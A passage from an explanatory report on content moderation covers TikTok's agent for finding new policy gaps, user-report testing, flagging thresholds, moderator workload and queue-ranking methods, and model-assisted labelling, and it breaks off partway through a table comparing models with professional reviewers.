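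The clearest gain was speed. In several past cases, the discovery team took an average of 4.1 days to identify a suspicious video, 7.4 days to settle with the policy team whether the existing rules covered it, and 14.3 days to change the policy, a total of 25.8 days. With the agent, discovery took 0.7 days and human review of the draft took 7.0, a total of 7.7. Faster software could now save less than a day, because human review takes about nine-tenths of the remaining time. Neither total includes the time to label new training data, which TikTok still does by hand.

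*VLM as Policy* (2025) describes an approach for the Chinese video company Kuaishou that adds new violations to a collection of cases every day instead of waiting for someone to rewrite the rules.

### False alarms and missed issues

The precision figures in the table are averages over the four classes, so they do not mean that 59% of the videos the system reported as new clickbait really were new. False alarms are hard to avoid because real cases are rare. About 1,300 of the clickbait test videos were variants or new issues, and about 23,400 were not. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of the larger group, it would add nearly 1,200 false candidates to the 1,300 real ones.

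The problem could be much worse on the live platform. New clickbait issues made up 5.3% of the videos in the test set but received less than 0.005% of views in the April test, about a thousandth of that share, though comparing videos with views gives only a rough estimate. Still, a policy team that adopts such a system should expect to reject many of its suggestions. Clustering reduces the work because a reviewer can dismiss a whole group after looking at a few examples.

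Yu and colleagues describe two false alarms in which the agent classed ordinary videos containing the words "Part 2" as cliffhangers that withhold an ending to get viewers to interact. Some clickbait uses "Part 2" this way, but a cook might use the same words after splitting a long recipe into two videos. The researchers plan to give the agent data on ratings, shares and comments, which might show whether viewers felt cheated.

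The agent also wrongly treated one video as already covered by the policy, possibly because it contained the policy's phrase "save the video". This kind of mistake is harder to correct than a false alarm because the second step removes the video, so no reviewer sees it.

The system can also miss an issue because it never examines the videos that show it. It processes about 30,000 videos a day, while TikTok's removal figures for early 2026 imply roughly 400 million daily uploads, so it checks fewer than one in 10,000. If those videos were chosen at random, a variant with 400 uploads a day would appear among them about once a month. Coverage would improve if TikTok chose videos that users had reported or that were gaining views quickly.

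All of these results come from TikTok's own employees and concern two fairly mild categories, whose policies already had 12 and 19 sub-categories. They show that the method can extend a detailed policy, but not how it would perform on fraud or child exploitation, where people have stronger reasons to disguise what they post.

### Discovery through user reports

Before TikTok introduced the agent, it found new issues through user reports and moderators' own screening. Users can object to a video without having a definition of what is wrong with it, but reporting forms reduce this advantage by asking them to choose a category.

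Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 people whose intimate images had appeared online without their consent. They found that reporting processes often forced complex harms into narrow forms. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) notes that even experts struggle to separate illegal content from content that is harmful but lawful, and that users' mistakes can misroute a report. Someone reporting the page that collects voice recordings might have to choose between "fraud" and "privacy", and the report could then reach a team whose definition of a violation the page does not meet.

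ITWeb Africa's *TikTok removes 885,000 Kenya videos* gives a worldwide "proactive removal rate" of 99.3% for the first quarter of 2026, meaning that nearly all the videos TikTok removed were taken down before anyone reported them. This does not show that reports are unnecessary, because the rate, like TikTok's recall figure, leaves out violations that TikTok did not recognise. If a moderator clears a new variant, it is not counted, however many people report it.

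Outside groups have tested what happens to reports:

- Maldita.es' *Le contamos a TikTok que más de 100 cuentas venden droga* (2026) describes how the Spanish fact-checking organisation reported more than 100 accounts that showed, sold or explained how to make the drug "tusi". TikTok found no violation in any of them.
- In an earlier test, Maldita.es (2026) reported 40 videos with links or QR codes leading to chat groups that share sexual images of children. TikTok left 70% of them online.
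- Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* describes a joint test with Maldita.es' foundation. The two groups reported over 300 French- and Spanish-language videos that contained climate misinformation. TikTok restricted few of them and reversed none of its decisions on appeal, while YouTube did not reply at all.
- Duffy, a CNN reporter, covered a test of 15 TikTok accounts that posted AI-generated videos of girls who appeared to be underage, in sexualised clothing or poses. About a week after researchers reported the accounts, 13 were still active.

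The results show that platforms can clear material even when it is correctly reported as a known violation. A report of something the policy omits is even less likely to succeed, because the moderator has no rule to apply. The testers chose material that they believed broke the rules, so the results do not show how often platforms mishandle ordinary reports. They also do not reveal many gaps in written policy, since TikTok already banned drug sales and sexualised images of minors.

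The drug test also suggests that the reporting route matters. Maldita.es reported 20 videos from the same accounts as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, and TikTok blocked 15 of them. TikTok still took no action when Maldita.es reported the accounts for repeatedly posting such videos. With only 20 videos, the test cannot show whether TikTok used different reviewers, different rules or a stricter standard for closing accounts.

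Repeated reports may be more useful for discovery than single ones. According to Social Media Today, TikTok received 56,549 reports of illegal hate speech in the EU in the second half of 2025. These covered 30,128 separate items, so nearly half of the reports were about an item that someone had already reported. If many users report an item and moderators keep clearing it, either the users are wrong or the policy has a gap. A platform could cluster such items the way TikTok clusters suspicious videos.

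*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) compared the written policy of the social network Bluesky with its moderation practice, working from outside the company. The researchers used embeddings to cluster the posts within each label Bluesky had applied, then compared the themes with the label's written description. A language model named the clusters so that people did not have to read disturbing posts. If the description does not mention a theme, moderators may have already stretched the rule to cover a new form of harmful content. The method cannot find violations that nobody labelled.

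### Screening by hand

*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how people can find unfamiliar violations themselves. The researchers looked for videos harmful to teenagers on Kwai and on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. They first browsed the recommendations, noted words that recurred in harmful videos and used these words to find more. Three trained annotators tested a first list of categories on 200 videos, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. The team then worked through five rounds of about 2,000 videos each and stopped when the last two rounds produced no new category.

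The annotators went through about 10,000 videos, a third of what TikTok's agent processes in a day, to produce a list of eight types of harm and a category for anything else. They could settle difficult cases by discussing them, but the list covers only what was circulating at the time. They would have to repeat much of the work to notice a new type of harm a few months later.

Screening the results of keyword searches can turn up more harmful content than screening recommended videos. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, set up accounts with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. The accounts scrolled through recommended videos, searched for words linked to types of harm, and scrolled again. A language model classed 35% to 56% of the search results as harmful, compared with 9% to 44% of the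 videos the same accounts had seen just before searching. But moderators need to know which words to search for, so the first example of a new variant still has to come from browsing, a report or software.

### Harmful videos that stay up

Independent researchers have also checked how long harmful videos remain available. In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues returned to videos their classifier had flagged in the previous months.

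| Platform | Month found | Minimum time since then | Still online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai | June 2025 | 6 months | 38.3% |
| Kwai | October 2025 | 3 months | 96.4% |
| Kwai | December 2025 | 1 month | 95.9% |
| Douyin | October 2025 | 3 months | 77.8% |
| Douyin | December 2025 | 1 month | 83.3% |

The low figure for June is probably due more to politics than to time. China ordered a nationwide crackdown on content harmful to minors in September 2025, after the June videos appeared and before the others did.

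Disguising harmful videos seems to help them stay online. Among 1,755 harmful videos that the researchers examined by hand, 11% used euphemisms or irony, such as "dimple art" for self-harm, and 23% added distractions such as irrelevant slogans, emojis or face filters. Videos with these disguises were more likely to remain online through the first month than those without them. A policy on self-harm could easily omit a phrase like "dimple art".

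However, some of the videos that stayed up may have been harmless. In tests on a collection that was half harmful, the classifier wrongly flagged 3.4% of the harmless videos. That rate must have been lower in ordinary recommendations on Douyin, where it flagged only 2.65% of all videos. But even at a rate of 1%, more than a third of those flags would be wrong, and a platform would have good reason to leave those videos up.

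Saffari and Pierri's figures for TikTok need similar care. Among videos recommended without any searching, their model classed between 22.5% and 48.6% as harmful, depending on the country and the account's age. In an earlier check on 300 videos, the model's agreement with native speakers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The model also refused about 1% of requests because of its provider's safety filters, which probably removed some of the most explicit videos from the count. A platform that relies on an outside company's model to look for severe violations could have the same problem.

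Neither study shows how many of these videos stayed up because of a gap in the policy. Zhou and colleagues based their categories on Chinese regulations, not on the platforms' internal definitions. A video can also stay up because a detector missed it or a moderator made a mistake. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare each video with the written policy in force at the time, but platforms rarely publish their policies in full.

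## Setting the flagging threshold, calculating the workload and ordering the queue

Hash matching, classifiers and discovery agents all produce more candidates than people can check. The platform has to choose a threshold, which determines how many moderators it needs and how many violations it misses.

### How many flags a threshold produces

Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day. Of these, 10,000 (0.1%) are violating variants, such as new versions of the banker clip, and the other 9,990,000 are harmless. The platform is choosing between two thresholds. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the software flags.

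| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Violations flagged | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| Total flags | 107,900 | 15,990 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 37.5% |
| Violations missed | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Review time at 40 seconds per flag | 1,199 hours | 178 hours |

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but there are 999 harmless posts for every violation. Out of every 1,000 posts, the software flags about ten harmless ones and, on average, 0.8 violations. The general formula is:

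precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

New variants are usually rare at first, which lowers precision. If only 1,000 of the 10 million posts were violations, the same detector's precision at the lower threshold would fall to 0.8%.

The difference between the two columns is more useful for choosing a threshold than either column alone. The lower threshold catches 2,000 more violations than the higher one but adds 91,910 flags. Only 2.2% of the added flags are violations, so moderators have to review about 46 of them to find one more violation, which takes about half an hour.

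To convert hours into staff, the platform needs to know how much of a shift moderators spend reviewing. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), an account of how Facebook simulated its review queues, warns that productive hours are often fewer than total working hours. If a moderator reviews for six hours of an eight-hour shift, the lower threshold requires 200 people on duty every day and the higher one requires 30. Posts arrive seven days a week and most people work five, so the platform has to employ about 280 moderators for the lower threshold or 42 for the higher one, before allowing for holidays, illness and training.

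### A check against real posts

Real detectors may perform much worse than the one in this example. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 of the 375 million public tweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022 and had three trained native speakers label each one. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, about three times the prevalence in the example.

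No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the languages. Many of the false flags were rude or aggressive tweets that did not attack a protected group. Such tweets made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5%. The researchers also tried GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model, which found most of the hate only by flagging many harmless tweets, though newer models may do better.

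The detectors were more useful for ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A moderator who reviewed only those would find hate in roughly one tweet in 22 (a precision of about 4.5%), compared with one in 345 in a random selection. A platform with 10 million posts a day would still have to review 320,000 of them to find half of the hate.

### When a review is worth its cost

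Suppose that a flagged post stays online unless a moderator removes it. A review then prevents harm only if the post breaks a rule, so the expected benefit is the probability of a violation multiplied by the harm that removal would avert. The platform should review the post if:

probability of violation × harm averted > cost of review

Dividing both sides by the harm averted gives the threshold:

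probability of violation > cost of review / harm averted

Tonneau and colleagues assume a wage of $20 an hour, so an eight-hour shift costs $160. In six productive hours, a moderator completes 540 reviews of 40 seconds each, so one review costs about 30 cents. If removing a violating post averts harm worth $10, the platform should review any post with more than a 3% chance of being a violation.

The average precision of a threshold can therefore be misleading. At the lower threshold in the example, 7.4% of flags are violations, well above 3%. But this average includes the flags the higher threshold would also produce. Only 2.2% of the added flags are violations, so on average they are not worth reviewing. Reviewing them costs about $27,200 a day and averts harm worth $20,000.

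The $10 figure is invented, and platforms have no market price for the harm done by a scam or a threat. Managers can instead calculate that the lower threshold is worthwhile only if catching each extra violation is worth more than about $13.60, then discuss whether that seems right for a particular rule. The answer will differ between rules, so a single threshold would be far too high for some violations and too low for others. If removing a post averts $1,000 of harm, as it might for material that exploits children, a review is worthwhile even when the probability of a violation is only 0.03%.

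The rule also depends on the scores being calibrated, which means that about 3% of posts with a score of 0.03 are violations. Scores for new variants are often too low, so a threshold that is right on average can still exclude those variants.

### Adding moderator errors and wrongful removals

So far, the calculation has assumed that moderators are always right. In practice, they miss some violations and remove some harmless posts. Wrongful removals harm the people who posted them and can lead to appeals. With these errors included, the platform should review a post if:

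p × s × H − (1 − p) × f × W > c

Here p is the probability of a violation, s is the share of violations that moderators recognise, H is the harm averted, f is the share of harmless posts that moderators wrongly remove, W is the cost of a wrongful removal, and c is the cost of a review. Solving for p gives:

p > (c + f × W) / (s × H + f × W)

If moderators recognise 90% of violations and wrongly remove 2% of harmless posts, and each wrongful removal costs $5, the threshold rises from 3% to about 4.4% (0.40 / 9.10).

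An error rate of 2% has a large effect when most flags are false. At the lower threshold, moderators would remove 7,200 violations and 1,998 harmless posts a day, so more than a fifth of their removals would be mistakes. At the higher threshold, they would remove 5,400 violations and about 200 harmless posts. With this error rate, the higher threshold's advantage in harm averted minus costs grows from about $7,200 to about $18,200 a day.

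More flags may not help with a gap in the written policy. If moderators recognise only 10% of the ads about the celebrity's will as violations, the threshold from the formula rises to 36%, and reviewing an ad with a probability of 22% is mostly a waste of time. The platform would gain more by changing the policy than by flagging more ads.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes a similar argument about checking answers written by AI. Ranking answers only by their probability of being wrong can use up limited review capacity on errors that reviewers have little chance of correcting. The proposed score also accounts for how much a reviewer can do, how serious the error is and how long the review takes. The benchmark did not measure how real reviewers behave, but moderation has the same problem. For example, sending a high-scoring post in Kiswahili to a moderator who doesn't read the language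 achieves little.

### What happens when flags arrive too fast

Suppose the platform chooses the lower threshold but has enough moderators for only 100,000 reviews a day. The queue then grows by 7,900 flags a day. After 30 days, 237,000 flags are waiting, and if moderators start with the oldest, a new flag waits more than two days. The delay keeps increasing until the platform hires more people, raises the threshold or discards some flags.

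Queues also form when moderators can keep up on average, because flags arrive in bursts and some reviews take longer than others. Makhijani and colleagues simulated moving one queue to a review centre in Texas. The centre's utilisation, the share of available time that its moderators spend on reviews, rose from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time from flag to decision rose from about 3 minutes to about 22.

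Such a small increase in work has a large effect because it uses up nearly all the free time. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from arrival to completion is inversely proportional to the share of time that is free. In the Texas simulation, free time fell from 59 hours to 7, or to about an eighth, and the time to a decision became about seven times as long. The 280 moderators calculated for the lower threshold would have no free time. Leaving 5% of their time free would require about 295 moderators.

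Delay matters because people can usually still see a post while it waits for review. If the banker clip gains 2,000 views an hour, about 100 more people will see it during a three-minute wait and about 750 during a 22-minute wait. After two days, the clip may already have had most of the views it will ever get. Removing it then prevents much less harm, so H in the formula falls as a flag waits, and some old flags are no longer worth the 30 cents it costs to review them.

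The platform therefore needs to plan its threshold and staffing together. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) proposes a method for balancing the costs of filtering and hiring against prediction errors and congestion. It also recommends choosing between detectors by the total harm from the delays they cause. A slightly more accurate detector may be the worse choice if its mistakes put urgent posts at the back of the queue.

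### Which flag to review first

Volunteer moderators on Reddit order their work in many ways. Some of those surveyed for *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) worked straight down the list. Some started with the oldest items unless something more serious was waiting, and others put user reports ahead of automated flags. One respondent advised new moderators to begin with user reports but personally began with posts that software had filtered. Several said the order did not matter as long as somebody dealt with every item.

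That is reasonable for a small community whose moderators regularly empty the queue. On a large platform that never empties it, the order determines which posts nobody reviews. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, list three ranking rules that platforms have used or considered:

- LinkedIn has ranked posts by their probability of breaking a rule.
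- Meta has multiplied this probability by the number of views in the most recent period.
- Researchers at Meta have also considered multiplying the probability by the number of views they expect the post to receive in future.

The table applies these rules to three posts from the earlier scam example, treating their scores as probabilities. The numbers of views are invented.

| Post | Probability | Views in the last hour | Expected further views | Probability × last hour's views | Probability × further views |
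|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker clip, cropped | 0.92 | 50 | 200 | 46 | 184 |
| Sales pitch with Cyrillic letters | 0.74 | 300 | 600 | 222 | 444 |
| Ad about a celebrity's will | 0.22 | 400 | 5,000 | 88 | 1,100 |

Each rule puts a different post first. Ranking by probability alone puts the cropped banker clip first, although few people will see it, and the new variant last. Only using the forecast of future views puts the ad about the will first.

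A fuller ranking also includes severity and review time:

priority = probability × severity × expected further views / review time

Makhijani and colleagues use the term "review value" for the harm that a review prevents relative to the effort it takes. If a platform orders its queue by this kind of measure and considers one view of a violent threat ten times as harmful as one view of a scam, it gives the threat ten times the weight. A long video that takes three times as long to review as an equally harmful picture gets a third of the picture's priority.

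There is no sign that Twitter ranked hate speech this way in 2022. When Tonneau and colleagues checked their sample five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone. Violent hate was no more likely to be gone than other hate, and tweets with more engagement were, if anything, less likely to be gone. The sample contained so few hateful tweets that the researchers could have detected only large differences. Scams, by contrast, were 29 percentage points more likely to be gone than neutral tweets.

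The researchers then simulated a queue ranked by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With the number of moderators the company had reported for each language, reviews prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate, measured by engagement, across six languages. Exposure fell meaningfully in English, French and German but barely in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. About 1,000 moderators were enough for a large reduction in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many to match it. The staffing figures come from late 2023, a year after the tweets and after the company had changed owners, so the simulation does not describe the moderation team at the time of the tweets.

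According to the same simulation, preventing 80% of exposure in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, and doing so in all eight languages would cost 7.9%. These estimates cover only written hate speech on one day and assume that moderators act soon after a tweet appears, but they suggest that the company could have afforded much more review in English, its largest language.

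### Facebook's QUEST simulator

Managers cannot easily test a new ranking rule or staffing level on a live queue. Moderators often work on several queues, so a change to one affects the others, and hiring decisions are hard to reverse. By 2021, Facebook was using a simulator called QUEST to test such changes before making them.

The QUEST simulator replayed past flags with their original arrival times, review times and numbers of views. It also reproduced moderators' schedules, languages and skills. Analysts could change one setting, such as a threshold or the number of moderators, and compare the results. Moderators had already judged these flags, so the simulator could count how many violations each arrangement would have caught.

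The simulator could reveal problems such as queue starvation, in which moderators never reach a queue because another always ranks higher. Makhijani and colleagues compared two ways of dividing work among three groups of queues, A, B and C. Most of the valuable reviews were in A and C. Under a strict ranking, moderators finished A before starting B, and B before starting C. The alternative gave 60% of assignments to A and C together and 40% to B.

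With few moderators, the strict ranking prevented more harm because nearly all the work went to A. With more moderators, the 60:40 split prevented more because they reached the valuable posts in C sooner. A platform that hires more moderators may therefore need to change its ranking.

Individual posts can also wait indefinitely if new posts with higher scores keep arriving. For one queue, Facebook tested a formula that raised a post's priority as it waited:

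priority = probability of escalation + α × a value that increases with waiting time

Escalation means somebody has passed a case on as urgent. With a larger α, fewer posts missed their review deadline, but urgent cases waited longer. The published graphs don't show Facebook's real figures, so they indicate the direction of this trade-off but not its size.

### When it pays to wait

More recent work deals with uncertain forecasts of views. Gocmen and colleagues, who include researchers at Meta, illustrate the problem with a queue that receives one text post and one video each period. A moderator can review only one post per period. Each unreviewed text post causes 2 units of harm in each of five periods, or 10 in total. Each unreviewed video causes 3 units in its first period. Half of the videos then cause no more harm, while the other half go viral and cause 6 units in each of the next four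 periods, or 27 in total. Nobody can tell the two kinds of video apart at first.

A new video causes 15 units of harm on average, so both of Meta's rules would put it ahead of the text post. If the moderator always reviews the new video, each review prevents an average of 15 units. The moderator could instead wait one period to see whether each video goes viral. If the previous video has gone viral, reviewing it now prevents 24 units. If it hasn't, the moderator reviews a new text post and prevents 10. This averages 17 units per review, because the moderator spends no time on videos that have stopped causing harm.

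For practical use, the researchers propose this ranking:

priority = probability × (views in the last period + predicted further views, capped at γ)

The cap, γ, limits the influence of rare viral successes. Suppose the ad about the will has an expected 5,000 further views because it has a one-in-ten chance of gaining 50,000 and otherwise gains none. A cap of 2,000 reduces the prediction to one-tenth of 2,000, or 200. The ad's priority is then 0.22 × (400 + 200) = 132, compared with 666 for the sales pitch and 230 for the cropped clip. It moves from first place to last, but will rise again if its views start to climb.

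The researchers tested the rule on the daily views of 14,041 YouTube videos. Violating videos received at least 3.6% fewer views under this rule than under Meta's two rules. The rule could also match their results with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. Its advantage was smaller in a separate test on simulated advertisements.

These savings may not carry over fully to a real platform. The researchers gave each video a random probability of violation between 0 and 1, so about half of the simulated queue broke the rules, compared with 7.4% of the flags at the lower threshold in the example. They also assumed that violating videos spread like other videos. Because the data contained only daily view counts, the test could not measure how well the rule works in the first few hours after upload.

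### Sending fewer posts when the queue is long

Ranking orders the posts already in the queue, but the platform also has to decide which posts to add. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this decision. "Deferring" means passing a decision from software to a person.

In the model, software assigns each new post to a type, based on features such as its format or wording. The software can estimate the average harm of each type, but only a moderator can tell how harmful a particular post is. The software first decides whether to keep or remove the post for the time being, then whether to send it for review. When a moderator becomes available, the software chooses which waiting post to assign. A harmful post left up does harm in every period until it is removed or people stop looking at it. Removing a harmless post also causes a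 loss in every period.

Platforms have typically used two fixed thresholds for the second decision. Software removes posts whose average expected harm is above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one and sends the rest to moderators.

One weakness of this approach is that an average can hide large differences within a type. In an invented example, harm is scored as a positive number and benefit as a negative one. Every crude joke scores 1. One in ten savings offers is a scam that scores 50, and the other nine each score −10, so the average for savings offers is 5 − 9 = −4. With thresholds at −2 and 2, the software sends the jokes to moderators and keeps all the savings offers. Reviewing the savings offers would uncover the scams, but reviewing the jokes is pointless because they all have the same score.

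Lykouris and Weng instead measure how much a review could improve on the best automatic decision:

loss avoided by review = smaller of (expected harm if kept, expected loss if removed) × number of periods the post is visible

Keeping a savings offer causes an expected harm of 0.1 × 50 = 5 per period, and removing it causes an expected loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Without a review, keeping the offer is the better choice, so a review could avoid an expected loss of 5 per period. The software can remove all the jokes without loss, so reviewing them avoids no loss.

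The other weakness of fixed thresholds is that the number of posts and moderators changes during the day. The same threshold can overload moderators in the evening and leave them with too little to do in the morning. Under the proposed rule, the software sends a post for review only if:

β × loss avoided by review ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

The factor β converts loss into a queue length. The researchers set it to 1 / √(K × L), where K is the number of types and L is the longest time that any post stays visible. With two types and 200 periods, β is 1 / √400 = 0.05. Reviewing a savings offer could avoid a loss of 5 × 200 = 1,000, which β converts into a queue length of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. The software therefore stops sending savings offers when more than 50 are waiting and starts again once moderators catch up.

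Lykouris and Weng simulated 500,000 periods in which the number of moderators alternated between nine and two. Their rule came close to the best result possible with the available staff. Five simpler policies did much worse, including one that adjusted to the numbers of arriving posts and available moderators but ignored the length of the queue. Sending everything to moderators was also risky, because posts could wait until nobody was looking at them any more. The simulation shows that the principle works, but because the posts were artificial, it doesn't show how much a real platform would gain.

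### Reviewing posts to learn about them

The rule needs an estimate of how harmful each type of post is. The software has no reliable estimate for a new type, and it can learn only from posts that moderators review. Fixed thresholds can prevent this learning. If the first estimate for a new type falls below the lower threshold, the software leaves up every post of that type and sends none for review, so moderators don't label any and the estimate never improves.

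A common remedy is "optimism", which means giving uncertain posts the highest score the evidence allows. Lykouris and Weng describe such a method at Meta, which recalibrates the scores of several classifiers as moderators make decisions. An unfamiliar type of post gets a high score at first, moderators review some examples, and the score moves towards its true value.

But optimism can fail when the queue is busy. In one of Lykouris and Weng's examples, half of all text posts are harmful, and many are already waiting when the first videos appear. Almost all the videos (95%) are harmful, but people stop watching them much sooner than they stop reading the text posts. Even with the highest possible score, reviewing a video seems to prevent less harm than reviewing a text post. The queue for text posts is also always longer, so moderators never review a video. The software therefore has no evidence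 that videos are harmful and keeps them all online.

This happens because the score includes only the harm that a review prevents from the post itself. A review also produces a label, which improves decisions about every later post of the same type. The researchers therefore add a second queue with room for just one post. The software puts a post there if it cannot yet determine whether posts of that type are harmful or harmless on average, and the next available moderator reviews that post first. In a simulation similar to the example, moderators reviewed no videos under optimism alone. With the extra queue, the software soon learned that videos were mostly harmful.

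The number of extra reviews can be small. With the simulation's formula and settings, about 90 reviewed videos would be enough to establish that the type is harmful on average, which would take one moderator an hour at 40 seconds per video. A type that is only slightly harmful would need many more reviews. Lykouris and Weng argue that setting aside a fixed share of staff to label posts wastes time because the share cannot adjust to changes in the workload.

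Three assumptions limit how much this method helps with new variants. The first is that the software can recognise when a post belongs to an unfamiliar type. If it groups the ad about the will with ordinary celebrity news, there will already be plenty of labels for that type and no reason to collect more. The model also assumes that moderators are always right, even where the policy has a gap. Finally, it assumes that the harmfulness of a type doesn't change, although scammers can start using a type of post that used to be safe.

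Reviewing a random sample of unflagged posts avoids the first problem, because the sample does not depend on how the software groups posts. Platforms can use the same kind of sample to estimate recall. But random review finds rare content slowly. If one post in 10,000 is an ad about the will, a team that checks 1,000 random posts a day will see one about every ten days.

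## Deciding which flagged items need a person

Software decides what to do with many flagged posts, so they never enter a moderator's queue. The order of the queue doesn't affect a new variant that software has already cleared, so a platform also has to choose which decisions to automate.

### Two thresholds with people in between

Under the usual two-threshold scheme, software decides what to do with posts that have extreme scores, and moderators review the rest. The scheme assumes that extreme scores are nearly always right, so moderators should spend their time on the doubtful posts in the middle.

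Suppose a platform applies thresholds of 0.90 and 0.30 to the ten posts from the first example. The software removes both versions of the banker clip. A moderator reviews five posts, including the news report and the sales pitch with Cyrillic letters. The ad about the celebrity's will scores 0.22, so it stays online without review, as do the recipe video and the holiday photo. This ad is the only one of the four scams that the written policy does not describe.

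A score of 0.22 looks like a fairly confident "no", but it may only show that the detector has never learned this type of scam. Many classifiers add up weighted pieces of evidence into a total, z, and convert it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a detector starts every post at −2.5, adds 1.25 if a well-known person appears and adds 4.75 if the post promises high returns. The banker clip has both features, so z is 3.5 and the score is 0.97. The ad about the will has only the well-known person, so z is −1.25 and the score is 0.22. Nothing in the ad counted as evidence that it was harmless. The formula produces a score even though the detector has no weight for a story about an inheritance.

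High scores can be unreliable too. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia and then applied it to Reddit comments. Its F1 fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6. Even among Reddit comments that scored at least 0.93, precision was only 0.58, so about 42 of every 100 automatic removals would have been mistakes. This problem is known as distribution shift, where the posts a model classifies in use differ from those in its training data. New variants cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

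Posts in the middle can also need more than one person. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) describes a Pakistani politician who told parliament in May 2023 that public officials, including himself, should be hanged. A news outlet posted a video of the speech on Facebook, where Meta's software flagged it 45 times as possible incitement. One reviewer found a violation and another found none. Policy experts then decided to leave the video up, and the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, agreed.

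### TikTok's labelling system

TikTok combines two thresholds with a procedure for settling such disagreements. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company labels about 200,000 videos a day. TikTok uses these labels to train its detectors and measure prevalence. It uses a separate system, with its own review and appeal stages, to decide whether to restrict or remove a video.

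When people did all the labelling, the procedure depended on the type of violation. For fairly clear issues such as clickbait, one annotator labelled each video and quality staff checked a random sample. For more subjective issues, such as sexually suggestive content, two annotators labelled each video independently and a third settled any disagreement.

A multimodal language model has now replaced one annotator in each procedure:

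- **Single review:** If the model's score is above the upper threshold or below the lower one, TikTok accepts the label without involving a person. Otherwise an annotator also labels the video. If the annotator and the model disagree, a second annotator has the deciding vote.
- **Dual review:** The model and one annotator both label every video. If they disagree, a second annotator has the deciding vote.

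In dual review, the model has only one vote, so it can never form a majority alone. TikTok could have saved more labour by adding a second or third model instead of more people. Chen and colleagues advise against this because additional models often give the same label as the first, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Single review saves work. Suppose the model is confident about 60 of 100 videos. Annotators label the other 40 and disagree with the model on 10, which then need a second annotator. People complete 50 reviews instead of 100.

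TikTok reports that the model reduced human labour by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotional content, such as misleading or overhyped advertising. After accounting for the cost of running its own models, the savings were 25%, 48% and 79%. Annotation had been costing the company tens of millions of dollars a month.

The researchers counted these savings only when the labels were at least as good overall as those from people alone. For sexually suggestive content, that standard was an F1 of 0.73, which leaves room for many errors. A model could also match people's overall quality but make different mistakes. For example, it could label thousands of familiar videos better than people do and still mislabel every example of a new variant.

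Quality staff check automatically accepted labels at the same rate as human ones. This gives a new variant a second, though possibly small, chance of reaching a person. If the staff checked 2% of labels and the model had confidently passed 100 ads like the one about the will, about two would appear in the sample. The staff might pass those too, because they apply the same written policy, and the wrong labels would stay in the detectors' training data. People now do the least labelling in promotional content, the category closest to investment scams.

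### Trying a stronger model first

A second automated check can review doubtful videos before a person does. Chen and colleagues also tested a classifier that passed its uncertain cases to a slower AI agent, which could consult earlier decisions, read longer definitions and enlarge part of a frame. Adding the agent raised F1 from 62.2 to 81.3 on sexually suggestive content and from 64.1 to 74.6 on clickbait.

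Using the agent for every video would take about seven and a half times as much computing as using the classifier. The agent takes 10 to 30 seconds per video, compared with 35 to 80 for a person.

These tests used roughly equal numbers of violating and harmless videos. If only one video in ten broke the rule, the combined system's precision on sexually suggestive content would fall from 88.5% to about 47% at the same error rates. This is one reason to accept only the most confident labels automatically.

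The agent also lacks some of the evidence a person has. It receives 16 still frames and a transcript of any speech, so it can miss fast movements and sounds that are not words. If a violation depends on the soundtrack, a confident "normal" from this agent is weak evidence that the video is harmless. A platform can use rules to send such videos to people regardless of score, for example when users report a sound.

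Language is another reason to route some videos differently. On sexually suggestive content, the agent wrongly flagged 13.2% of harmless videos in its weakest language group, compared with 8.6% overall. Chen and colleagues say TikTok needs a broader audit before it accepts a larger share of labels automatically. In the meantime, separate thresholds for each language could help if the platform has enough reliable labels to set them.

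### Models compared with professional reviewers

How much a platform loses by automating a decision depends on how well people would have made it. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi et al., 2025) compared six multimodal models with professional reviewers at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing beside unsuitable videos. The test used 1,500 videos in about a dozen languages, split equally among three subjects: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. The table compares the reviewers with four of the models.

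| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
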